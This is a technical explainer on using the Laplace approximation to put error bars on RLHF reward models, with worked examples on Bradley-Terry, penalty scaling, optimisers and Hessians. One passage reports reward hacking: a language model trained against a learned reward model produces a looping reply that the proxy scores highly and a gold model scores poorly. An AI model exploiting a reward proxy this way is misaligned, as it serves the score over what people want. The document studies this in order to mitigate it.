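# The Laplace approximation of a reward model's posterior

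## Reward models and the posterior over their weights

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons and then use it to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward alone doesn't show how well the comparisons support it. The Laplace approximation provides this information as an error bar. It treats the reward model's weights as uncertain and replaces the exact probability distribution over them, which has no usable formula, with a Gaussian (normal) distribution centered on the most probable weights. A short calculation with this Gaussian then gives the error bar for any reward.

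### From comparisons to a loss

Each data point records an annotator's choice between two responses to a prompt x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The record contains only the prompt, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. It doesn't include how much better the preferred response was, or whether the annotator chose it for the correct name, the caution or the length.

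Getting scores out of such records takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that happens to share its title with the survey, derives it in two steps. Give every item a positive strength p, and let item i beat item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Then write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any real number, and divide top and bottom by the winner's strength. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt the result is

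P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

Training looks for the weights under which the observed choices were most probable. Since the probability of all the choices together is a product of many factors, it is easier to take the logarithm and flip the sign, which yields the cross-entropy loss:

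L(θ) = −Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)),

with θ for the weights and the sum over all N comparisons. A comparison that the model gets right by a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, a tie adds 0.69, and a comparison that it gets wrong by 2 adds 2.13. Many programs average over the comparisons instead of summing, which changes nothing until a penalty term joins the loss.

### The embedding and the linear head

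A reward model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. For a prompt and response together, the language model computes a long vector of numbers, the embedding z, often the internal state at the last token of the text. Liu and colleagues list typical lengths: 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. A final layer, the linear head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products:

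r(x, y) = θᵀz.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, which here is θᵀ(z⁺ − z⁻), or θᵀd, where d is the feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response. As Liu and colleagues point out, this is logistic regression on feature differences, one of the best-understood models in statistics. Developers often train the language model and the head together, but if they freeze the language model, θ is the only unknown, which reduces the problem from billions of weights to a few thousand.

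Adding 5 to every reward changes no preference probability, because the 5 cancels in every difference. The zero point of the reward scale therefore cannot be determined from the comparisons, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Any part of the embedding that is identical for both responses in every comparison, such as a component that encodes only the topic of the prompt, also cancels in d. The likelihood is then flat in the corresponding weight, however many comparisons there are.

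This can make error bars misleading. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, discusses the problem for ensembles, in which developers train several reward models and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. Two members of an ensemble can agree on every preference and still differ by a large constant, so the spread overstates the uncertainty. The paper's remedy is an extra term in the loss that pulls all rewards towards zero. In the Bayesian treatment, the prior has a similar effect.

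### What a single score leaves out

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, but its users search beyond them. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the user keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that all n are equally good and that the reward model's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score then overstates its quality by about 1.5 on average when n is 10, and by about 3.2 when n is 1,000. The overstatement grows because the search has more errors to choose from, even though the reward model is the same. The winner is also more likely to come from where errors tend to be larger, as one would expect them to be far from the training data.

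Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure through training. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) show an extreme case in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained a language model against a learned reward model and tracked its progress with a more comprehensive "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the language model ended up repeating a loop of phrases about ensuring compliance and quality. The reward model used in training scored this reply 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9. The gap of 8 means little, since each model has its own arbitrary zero. The trend is better evidence, as the first score kept rising over the course of training while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps.

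The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained language model has moved from its starting point. This helps, but it penalizes every departure from the old behaviour, even where the reward model has plenty of data. An error bar on the reward would allow a more selective penalty, aimed at outputs whose reward is uncertain.

When the Bradley–Terry model outputs a probability near one half, the next label is hard to predict, but the estimate of that probability may still be precise. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer one response to another. The next annotator's label then has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which more data will not reduce. This randomness in the labels is called aleatoric uncertainty. The 60% share must also be estimated, with a standard error of about 0.15 after ten labels and 0.015 after a thousand. This second kind of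 uncertainty, called epistemic, comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate.

Write p_θ for the preference probability σ(θᵀd) under weights θ, and Y for the label, 1 or 0. The total variance of the label splits exactly:

Var[Y] = Var_θ[p_θ] + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)].

The variance of p_θ across plausible weights is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average of p_θ(1 − p_θ) is the aleatoric part. An ordinary reward model has a single θ, so it sets the epistemic part to zero. If it gives a looping response a score of 7.1, that response has a probability close to 1 of beating nearly any rival, so choosing it appears to carry little risk.

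*RewardUQ* notes that, under the standard assumptions, the reward carries only epistemic uncertainty, because each response has one fixed reward and the logistic function accounts for all the noise in the labels. Some researchers assume instead that the reward is noisy too, with a Gaussian spread that varies from response to response. This flattens the logistic curve towards one half and makes the model's reported uncertainty partly aleatoric. The Laplace approximation as applied to reward models takes the standard view. That view makes the strong assumption that all annotators share one reward function, and a narrow error bar is no evidence that they do.

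### Bayes' rule, and the integral that gets in the way

To have more than one θ in play, one needs a probability distribution over θ. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a distribution that describes the weights before any comparison. The usual choice is N(0, λ⁻¹I), a Gaussian in which all weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior precision. With λ = 1, a weight lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 95%; a larger λ holds the weights closer to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices given θ:

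p(θ | D) = (1/Z) · exp(−(λ/2)‖θ‖²) · ∏ᵢ σ(θᵀdᵢ).

Here D is the set of comparisons, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and p(θ | D) is the posterior, the distribution over the weights given D. The posterior is narrow in directions that the comparisons determine well. In a direction orthogonal to every feature difference, the likelihood is constant, so the posterior is the same as the prior.

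The constant Z, which makes the posterior integrate to 1, is hard to compute. If annotators gave numerical ratings with Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood would be quadratic in θ. The logarithm of the prior is also quadratic, so their sum would be quadratic and the posterior would be exactly Gaussian. With the logistic likelihood, the log-likelihood is a sum of terms of the form log σ(t), which is close to the straight line t when t is very negative and flattens out near zero when t is large. These terms are not quadratic, and no standard formula gives the integral of a product of logistic functions and a Gaussian. A computer can quickly do the integral numerically for one weight, but for 4,096 weights, a grid of only ten points per weight would have 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ points.

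Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, describe the same obstacle for a related model, a yes-or-no classifier with a Gaussian prior on its underlying function. They used Monte Carlo sampling, which draws many random values from the posterior, as the standard for judging faster methods. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), on models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, likewise calls posterior inference over reward hypotheses "generally intractable" and uses a weighted ensemble instead.

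The Laplace approximation avoids the integral by replacing the posterior everywhere with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The peak is at θ_MAP, the weights with the highest posterior density (MAP stands for maximum a posteriori). Close to the peak, a smooth log-posterior is approximately a downward parabola, and a log-density that is a downward parabola belongs to a Gaussian. The sharper the peak, the narrower the Gaussian, because small changes to the weights would fit the comparisons and the prior much worse. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H of the negative log-posterior, and its inverse is the covariance matrix of the Gaussian. The approximation therefore replaces an integral over thousands of dimensions with a matrix inversion and an optimisation, for which machine learning has good methods.

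### Where the method comes from

Pierre-Simon Laplace published the idea in 1774 in a memoir on inverse probability, as reasoning from observed outcomes back to the unknown quantity behind them was then called. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, rates the memoir as arguably the most influential article in mathematical statistics before 1800. One of its applications was the binomial problem of estimating a success rate from a count of successes, which is also the problem posed by repeated comparisons of the same two responses.

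David MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), which put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, he argued for averaging a classifier's output over the posterior instead of computing it at the most probable weights. The averaged output is less extreme, and he found that it performed better. He used the same framework to choose the strength of weight decay, also called the ℓ2 penalty.

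*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) brought the Laplace approximation to preference data. Its model uses an unobserved preference function instead of a weight vector. A Gaussian prior is placed directly on the function's values, one per item, with a kernel that makes similar items have similar values. The likelihood uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic function, because the model assumes that Gaussian noise disturbs each value before the comparison. Chu and Ghahramani proved that finding the posterior's peak is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a lower local peak. They then approximated the posterior with a Gaussian centered at the peak, matching the curvature of the log-posterior there. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, which was manageable for the benchmarks of 2005 but would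 be very slow for a modern preference dataset with tens of thousands of pairs.

Researchers began applying the approximation to language-model reward models in 2024. Yang and colleagues applied it to low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added alongside a language model's frozen weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies it only to the head, which has about 512 parameters, and uses the resulting uncertainty to decide which comparisons to request from people. Both methods apply the approximation after ordinary training and leave the trained model unchanged. This is much of its appeal, because someone who already has a reward model can add error bars without training a second one.

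### A running example

A case with a single weight can be worked out by hand. Suppose an annotator makes ten comparisons, each between a response that has some feature (say, a worked example) and one that lacks it. The annotator prefers the response with the feature eight times and the other response twice.

Let the embedding be one number, z = 1 with the feature and z = 0 without it. The head then has one weight θ, the rewards are θ and 0, and θ is also the difference between them. The feature difference d, preferred minus rejected, is +1 in the eight comparisons that the feature won and −1 in the two that it lost. The prior precision is λ = 1. Up to the constant Z, the posterior density is therefore

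σ(θ)⁸ · σ(−θ)² · exp(−θ²/2).

With only one weight, numerical integration also gives the exact posterior, which provides a standard to check the Gaussian against.

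## Finding the posterior mode with an ℓ2 penalty

The Laplace approximation needs the peak of the posterior before it can measure the curvature there. Taking the logarithm of the posterior and flipping its sign turns the search for the peak into a minimisation. The logistic factors become the cross-entropy loss, and the Gaussian prior becomes a sum of squares. The constant Z becomes log Z, which doesn't depend on θ and so can't move the peak. Up to that constant, the negative log-posterior is

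J(θ) = −Σᵢ log σ(θᵀdᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The weights that minimise J are θ_MAP. A prior with precision λ adds λ/2 times the squared length of θ to the sum of the losses, and this second term of J is the ℓ2 penalty. The link between prior and penalty is textbook material, and Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, introduces the prior as a form of regularization for linear regression. Raising a weight from 1 to 2 increases the penalty by 1.5λ, so it lowers J only if the sum of the losses falls by more than that.

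At the minimum the gradient of J is zero, which gives

λθ_MAP = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)dᵢ, where pᵢ = σ(θ_MAPᵀdᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice the annotator made. Each comparison pulls the weights along its feature difference with strength 1 − pᵢ, and the penalty pulls them back towards zero. The strength of a comparison's pull falls from nearly 1 for very improbable choices to nearly 0 for very probable ones.

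In the running example, eight comparisons pull θ up and two pull it down, so the condition is 8(1 − σ(θ)) − 2σ(θ) = λθ, or 10σ(θ) + λθ = 8. With λ = 1, the solution is θ = 0.897. Without a penalty, it is log 4 = 1.386, which reproduces the observed 80%. The prior lowers the estimated preference for the feature from 80% to 71%. This correction is large because ten comparisons are little evidence. With 800 wins out of 1,000, the same prior would lower the mode only from 1.386 to 1.378.

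### Why there is exactly one mode

Take any direction v of length 1 in the space of weights. The second derivative of J along v is

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(vᵀdᵢ)² + λ,

with the probabilities pᵢ now computed at whatever θ one has reached. No term in the sum is negative and λ is positive, so J curves upwards in every direction at every point. In other words, J is strictly convex. It can't have two minima, because J would then be lower halfway between them than at either one.

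Strict convexity doesn't guarantee that J has a minimum (eˣ is strictly convex and has none), so we need to show that one exists. The loss is never negative, so J(θ) is at least (λ/2)‖θ‖². At θ = 0 every comparison is a tie, and J equals n log 2, where n is the number of comparisons. J(θ) is therefore larger than J(0) whenever θ is longer than √(2n log 2/λ). This means we only need to consider the closed ball of that radius, where J must have a minimum because it is continuous. In the running example the radius is 3.72.

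Without the penalty, the loss can have more than one minimizer. It is flat along any direction orthogonal to every feature difference, so weights that fit the comparisons equally well can give different rewards to responses unlike those in the dataset. The penalty makes the minimizer unique. θ_MAP is then a weighted sum of feature differences, so its component in any of these flat directions is zero.

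All this assumes frozen embeddings. If training also changes the language model, J is no longer convex. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the rewards, so every mode is one of many equally good modes.

The mode also depends on the choice of variable. In the running example, converting the mode of θ to a preference probability p = σ(θ) gives 0.710, but the mode of the posterior over p is 0.743. The modes differ because a density measures probability per unit of a variable, and changing the variable stretches some regions more than others. The convention for reward models is to use the weights as the variable.

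### Perfectly separable comparisons

Comparisons are separable if some weight vector v gets all of them right, meaning vᵀdᵢ > 0 for every i. Scaling v up then increases every margin and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as v grows but never reaches it, so the unpenalized problem has no solution.

If the feature in the running example had won all ten comparisons, the loss would be 10 log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls from 0.067 at θ = 5 to 0.0005 at θ = 10. An optimizer would keep raising θ for as long as it ran, so the final weight would depend on the number of steps.

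Longer embeddings make separation more likely. If the n feature differences dᵢ are linearly independent, which requires n to be no larger than the length of the embedding, some v satisfies vᵀdᵢ = 1 for every i, so the comparisons are separable whatever the annotators chose. A head on a 4,096-number embedding could therefore fit 4,000 random labels perfectly. A dataset of tens of thousands of pairs usually contains enough contradictions to prevent separation, but separation is likely in a project that starts with a few hundred labels.

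With the penalty, the mode for ten wins out of ten is finite. It is 1.63 for λ = 1, 5.25 for λ = 0.01 and about 9.3 for λ = 0.0001. The corresponding preference probabilities are 84%, 99.5% and 99.99%, all from the same ten comparisons. The data determine only the sign of the weight, and the prior largely determines its size. For eight wins out of ten the choice between small values of λ hardly matters, since the mode is 1.378 at λ = 0.01 and 1.386 with no penalty at all. (The Gaussian also fits the posterior less well when the data are separable.)

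### Summed and averaged losses

Dividing J by n doesn't move its minimum:

J(θ)/n = −(1/n)Σᵢ log σ(θᵀdᵢ) + (λ/(2n))‖θ‖².

A program that averages the loss must therefore use the penalty coefficient λ/(2n). If it keeps λ/2, its objective multiplied by n is the summed loss plus (nλ/2)‖θ‖², so the prior precision is nλ instead of λ.

In the running example with λ = 1, this mistake changes the condition to σ(θ) + θ = 0.8, and the mode drops from 0.897 to 0.240. The model then gives a feature that won 80% of its comparisons only a 56% chance of being preferred. More data at the same win rate wouldn't help, because the implied prior strengthens in proportion to the number of comparisons. The averaged objective has the same minimum with 800 wins out of 1,000 as with eight million out of ten million. Under a fixed prior, the mode would approach the maximum-likelihood estimate as the data grew.

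| Feature's wins | Objective | Mode | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | no penalty | 1.386 | 80% |
| 8 of 10 | summed loss, λ = 1 | 0.897 | 71% |
| 8 of 10 | averaged loss, penalty λ/2, λ = 1 | 0.240 | 56% |
| 10 of 10 | no penalty | none (infinite) | tends to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | summed loss, λ = 1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 10 of 10 | summed loss, λ = 0.01 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

The equations in *RewardUQ* scale the ℓ2 penalty inconsistently. The paper obtains θ_MAP by adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the cross-entropy loss averaged over the comparisons, but its Hessian is a sum over the comparisons plus λI, which belongs with the summed loss. One of its training sets, UltraFeedback, has about 62,000 pairs. With λ = 0.01, the formula for the mode implies a prior precision of 62,000 × 0.01 = 620, while the formula for the Hessian implies a precision of 0.01. The prior standard deviation of each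 weight is about 0.04 in the first case and 10 in the second.

Implementing the equations as printed would give a Gaussian with the center of one posterior and the width of another. Where the comparisons determine a weight well, the data dominate the Hessian and the prior hardly affects the width. In a direction that the comparisons give no information about, the error bar would be about 250 times as wide as it should be under the prior used to find the center. *RewardUQ* multiplies the error bars of its Bayesian head by 0.5 before using them, but no single factor can correct both cases. Tuning λ can't correct them either, because the same number would have to serve as two different precisions.

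The experiments may have scaled the penalty differently from the equations. According to the README of the *RewardUQ* code, its trainers extend RewardTrainer, a class from the TRL library for training language models, but that description doesn't specify the scaling. It is safest to check the scaling in the source code before reusing a value of λ from the paper.

Averaging is harmless if it is applied throughout. A Farmonaut-hosted copy of the documentation for scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, gives the averaged loss, gradient and Hessian for a linear model. The penalty strength in that convention is λ/n. The averaged Hessian is n times smaller than the Hessian of J, so it needs to be multiplied by n before it is inverted to get a covariance.

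Training in small batches can also lead to a wrongly scaled penalty. The average loss over a batch estimates the average over the whole dataset, so the matching penalty is still (λ/(2n))‖θ‖², where n is the number of pairs in the whole dataset. Summing the loss over a batch of 64 and adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² at every step implies a prior precision of nλ/64, which is nearly a thousand times λ for 62,000 pairs.

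### Getting to the mode and checking it

For a linear head, finding the mode is a standard optimization problem. The language model computes each embedding once, and the optimization then uses only the stored vectors. Gradient descent works but can take many steps because J is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others.

Newton's method also uses the curvature, replacing θ with θ − H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of J and H the Hessian, both at the current θ. In the running example with λ = 1, it moves from 0 to 0.857, 0.8967 and then 0.8969, while the gradient goes from −3 to −0.12, −0.0007 and then nearly zero. With 4,096 weights the Hessian has about 17 million entries, which fit easily in memory, and the Laplace approximation uses that matrix anyway. For longer embeddings, L-BFGS avoids storing the Hessian by estimating the curvature from the last few gradients.

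A full Newton step can move θ farther from the mode, even though convexity guarantees that there is only one mode. In the running example with λ = 0.01, the curve is so flat at θ = 5 that a first step from there overshoots to −20.9, and the next one lands near 800. The usual safeguard is to halve a step until it lowers J by enough.

The gradient g of J, computed over all the comparisons, can be used to check that the optimizer has reached the mode. Because J curves upwards by at least λ in every direction, the distance to the mode is at most ‖g‖/λ. This bound always holds but is often loose. It also helps identify tolerances that are less strict than they look. For example, with 62,000 comparisons, a gradient norm of 0.00001 on the averaged objective corresponds to 0.62 on J. With λ = 0.01, the bound on the distance is then 62, which is useless for weights of ordinary size.

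A more informative check is √(gᵀH⁻¹g), which is approximately the distance to the mode in posterior standard deviations. If it is 0.1, no response's reward is off by more than about a tenth of that reward's posterior standard deviation, so further optimization would make little practical difference. After the first Newton step above, it is 0.07.

### Why AdamW's weight decay is a different penalty

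Weight decay and the ℓ2 penalty are equivalent under plain gradient descent. If g now stands for the gradient of the loss alone, a step of size η on J gives θ − η(g + λθ), which equals (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg. The step shrinks every weight by the same fraction, ηλ, and subtracts the ordinary gradient step, ηg.

Most developers train neural networks with Adam or AdamW, however. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. AdamW, which *RewardUQ* uses and credits to Loshchilov and Hutter (2019), applies the shrinkage separately, outside the division. Its authors call this decoupled weight decay. For each weight the update is

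θ ← θ − η(m/(√v + ε) + κθ),

where m is a running average of the gradient, v a running average of its square, ε a tiny constant and κ the weight-decay setting. The weight settles, on average, where m = −κ(√v + ε)θ. The posterior mode requires g = −λθ. AdamW therefore behaves as if every weight had its own prior precision of about κ√v. That quantity depends on how noisy the weight's gradient is, and so on the batch size. It isn't a prior that anyone chose before seeing the data, and the λI in the Hessian doesn't describe it.

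The difference is clearest without noise, when every batch contains all ten comparisons of the running example. Then v approaches the square of the gradient, and m/√v approaches ±1 whatever the gradient's size. With κ = 1, the weight settles at 1.00 whether the loss is summed or averaged, whereas the mode for λ = 1 is 0.897. With κ = 0.01 and a learning rate that falls to zero, the weight settles at 1.386, the value it would reach with no prior.

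The remedy is to add the penalty to the loss and set the optimizer's own weight decay to zero, as *RewardUQ* did. Adam still rescales the steps, which changes the path the weights take, but they can converge only where the gradient of J is zero. With enough steps and a suitable learning rate, the weights reach the minimum of whatever objective the code implements, so the penalty still has to be scaled correctly relative to the rest of the loss.

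The two penalties are easy to confuse in practice. laplace-torch is a Python library that adds Laplace approximations to trained networks. Its reward modeling example trains a small reward model on ten random pairs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.001. Training runs for ten epochs (passes through the data) in batches of at most three, for a total of forty updates. At PyTorch's default learning rate of 0.001, these updates move a typical weight by no more than about 0.04, and the decay shrinks the weights by a total of 0.004%. The script then fits the approximation and chooses a prior precision afterwards, without retraining. The library's source code sets the mean of the Gaussian to the network's current parameters, whatever they are. That is fine for demonstrating the software on random labels, but someone who followed the same steps with a real reward model would have no reason to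 think that the weights were a mode for the chosen prior precision.

### Stopping before the mode

*RewardUQ* trained its models for a single epoch, which is about 970 updates for the linear head on UltraFeedback with a batch size of 64. The cosine learning rate schedule makes the steps very small towards the end, so the weights stop moving even if the gradient hasn't vanished. A flat loss curve is therefore not evidence that the weights have reached a mode.

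Stopping gradient descent early acts much like using a stronger prior. In the running example with λ = 1, gradient descent from zero with η = 0.1 reaches 0.496 after two steps, which is the mode for a prior precision of 3.6. If someone stopped there and computed the Hessian with λ = 1, the center and width would again come from different priors, even though every formula was correct. With many weights, the match to a prior is only rough, because gradient descent moves quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones.

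The head's starting weights also affect the result. In a direction where the comparisons contribute no gradient, only the penalty moves the weights. If the head starts from random values, as is common, those values have to decay to zero. Under plain gradient descent with η = 0.01 and a penalty coefficient of 0.01, 970 steps remove only 9% of them. The rest adds arbitrary amounts to the rewards of unfamiliar responses, for which the error bars matter most.

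Stopping early can still help, because a reward model that trains for too long can fit the quirks of its annotators. If the stopped weights predict new comparisons better than the mode does, as they may, that suggests λ is too small. A larger λ can limit much of the same overfitting through the prior, which the Hessian takes into account.

The approximation is also inaccurate away from the mode. If the gradient g at the chosen weights θ isn't zero, the parabola that matches J there has its lowest point elsewhere, at θ − H⁻¹g, which is where one Newton step would land. From 0.496, that step leads to 0.880, close to the true mode of 0.897. Correcting the weights therefore takes little compute for a linear head. After training the reward model in whatever way works best, one can freeze the language model, store the embeddings of the comparisons, and run Newton's method or L-BFGS on the head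 until the gradient is close to zero.

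## Computing the Hessian and the covariance

Once the mode is known, the width of the Gaussian depends on how sharply J curves there. Write δ = θ − θ_MAP for a step away from the mode. A Taylor expansion of J to second order gives

J(θ_MAP + δ) ≈ J(θ_MAP) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of J and H its Hessian, both at the mode. The gradient is zero there, so the middle term vanishes. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−J), and the first term is a constant, so close to the mode

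p(θ | D) ≈ constant · exp(−½δᵀHδ).

A Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ has a density proportional to exp(−½(θ − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − m)). The two expressions agree if m = θ_MAP and Σ = H⁻¹, so the Laplace approximation is N(θ_MAP, H⁻¹). With one weight, H is a single number and the standard deviation is 1/√H.

In the running example H is 3.06, so the standard deviation is 0.572. The parabola rises by exactly 0.5 at one standard deviation from its lowest point. J rises by 0.47 on the upper side and 0.52 on the lower side, so the match is good at this distance. *The Laplace approximation applied to Bayesian logistic regression*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, explains that more data usually improve the match because the posterior narrows, so the expansion has to hold only over a short distance. The notes also warn that some people use "the Laplace approximation" to mean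 the estimate of the constant Z from the same expansion, rather than the Gaussian.

### Keeping the signs right

Minus signs are easy to lose here because some authors expand J and others expand the log-posterior, which is −J plus a constant. The Hessian of the log-posterior is negative definite at the mode, so the covariance is minus its inverse. Ting writes H for this Hessian and A for its negative, which *RewardUQ* calls H.

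Yang and colleagues expand the log-posterior, and their printed formulas contain two wrong signs. Their expansion subtracts the second-order term where it should add it. Since the Hessian of the log-posterior is negative, subtracting the term would make the density grow with distance from the mode. Their formula for the covariance is also wrong, because it adds λI to the Hessian of the log-likelihood where it should subtract it. The correct version is

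Σ = −(∇² log p(D | θ) − λI)⁻¹.

In the running example, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is −2.06. The correct formula gives a variance of 1/3.06 = 0.327. The printed formula gives 1/1.06 = 0.945, as if the prior had removed information. In a direction that the comparisons don't constrain, the printed formula gives a variance of −1/λ. Code with this error would soon end up taking the square root of a negative number, so the slips probably didn't affect the experiments.

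Checking the eigenvalues of H reveals such mistakes. Comparisons can only add curvature, so every eigenvalue must be at least λ, and the variance in any direction can be at most 1/λ.

### What each comparison adds

The loss from one comparison is −log σ(t), where t = θᵀd is the margin, the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of σ(t) is σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). The first derivative of the loss with respect to t is therefore −(1 − σ(t)), and the second is σ′(t). By the chain rule, each differentiation with respect to θ also brings out a factor d. One comparison thus contributes σ′(t)ddᵀ, where ddᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of d. The penalty contributes λI. Adding everything up gives

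H = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ + λI, where wᵢ = σ′(rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

In the running example, every d is +1 or −1, so ddᵀ = 1 for all ten comparisons. The weight at the mode is 0.710 × 0.290 = 0.206, and H = 10 × 0.206 + 1 = 3.06.

The curvature weight w is largest for a tie, where it equals 1/4. It falls to 0.197 at a margin of 1, 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.0066 at a margin of 5. With the same feature difference, about 38 comparisons at a margin of 5 add as much curvature as one tie.

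A tie gives the most information about the margin, even though its label is the noisiest. If the true margin were larger by a small amount ε, the preference probability would change by about wε, so its sensitivity to the margin is w. The variance of the label is also w. The precision of a margin estimate from one label is the squared sensitivity divided by this variance, which is w²/w = w. In a lopsided comparison the label has little noise, but the probability hardly responds to the margin, and the second effect is stronger.

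*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing which responses annotators should compare, derives the same factor for reward models that need not be linear, with the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights replacing the embedding. It concludes that comparisons are most informative when the two responses are of similar quality but have very different gradients. Similar quality alone is not enough, because when the responses are nearly identical, d is almost zero and so is ddᵀ.

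The weight w doesn't depend on the observed label. If the annotator had chosen the other response, d would change sign, but ddᵀ and σ′ would stay the same. In the running example, each of the eight wins and two losses adds 0.206 to H. Labels affect H only by moving the mode. With five wins out of ten, the mode is 0, w is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.535. With ten wins out of ten, the mode is 1.63, w is 0.137 and the standard deviation is 0.650. The unanimous result leaves more uncertainty about the parameter's size, but less about its sign.

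Since w depends on the fitted margins, it is only as accurate as the fit. The prior also affects w. At the unpenalized estimate of 1.386, the ten comparisons would contribute a curvature of 1.6, but the prior pulls the mode down to 0.897, where they contribute 2.06. The prior therefore narrows the Gaussian both by adding the term λI and by moving the mode to a point where the likelihood curves more.

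### Which directions the comparisons determine

With thousands of weights, the useful way to read H is through its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Let q be an eigenvector of length 1 of the data's part of H, Σwᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ. Its eigenvalue is

s = Σᵢ wᵢ(qᵀdᵢ)²,

which is large if many comparisons, especially close ones, involve responses that differ along q. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ and leaves the eigenvectors alone. Inverting the matrix inverts the eigenvalues, so the posterior variance along q is

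1/(s + λ).

If s = 0, this is the prior variance, 1/λ. If s equals λ, the comparisons have halved the variance, and if s is 99 times λ, they have reduced it by 99%. When s is much smaller than λ, the prior almost entirely determines the width. In that case, lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 1 to as much as 10, regardless of which responses the annotators preferred.

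Each comparison adds at most one new direction to those the data constrain. With 500 comparisons and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, at least 3,596 perpendicular directions keep exactly the prior variance. A larger dataset may leave no such directions, but if the compared responses rarely differ along a direction, the data term's eigenvalue there can still be far below λ.

Adding a second feature to the running example shows what an undetermined direction means. Suppose that the responses with a worked example were also always the long ones, and let a second weight reward length. Every feature difference is now (1, 1) or (−1, −1). By symmetry the two weights have the same mode, 0.539, and the curvature weight there is 0.189. The Hessian is

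| | worked example | length |
|---|---|---|
| **worked example** | 2.89 | 1.89 |
| **length** | 1.89 | 2.89 |

One eigenvector points along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4.79, and the other along (1, −1), with eigenvalue λ = 1. The comparisons therefore reduce the standard deviation of the sum of the two weights from 1.41 under the prior to 0.65, while the standard deviation of their difference stays at 1.41. We can infer from the ten comparisons that the annotator likes something about these responses, but we can't tell whether it is the worked example or the length, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

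The inverse of this matrix also has a negative off-diagonal entry, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.65 between the two weights. If the worked example explains more of the preference, length must explain less. The standard deviations of the individual weights don't show this.

Without the prior, the eigenvalue along (1, −1) would be zero and H would have no inverse. Notes from the University of Edinburgh describe this as a common problem in models with many parameters, where changes in some weights can offset each other and leave the predictions the same. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies the classical theory of experimental design to reward models, addresses the same problem in the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about a parameter. For the linear Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information is the part of H that comes from the data. The paper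 adds I/σ² to keep the determinant from being zero. This term has the same form as λI, with σ² as the prior variance.

### Dropping the weights

Some methods use a simpler matrix, with every w replaced by 1:

V = Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use it to decide which comparisons to send to annotators. *RewardUQ* follows them and describes their method as omitting the weights, but only the practical version of their algorithm does so. The theoretical version, for which they prove a guarantee, uses the weighted H.

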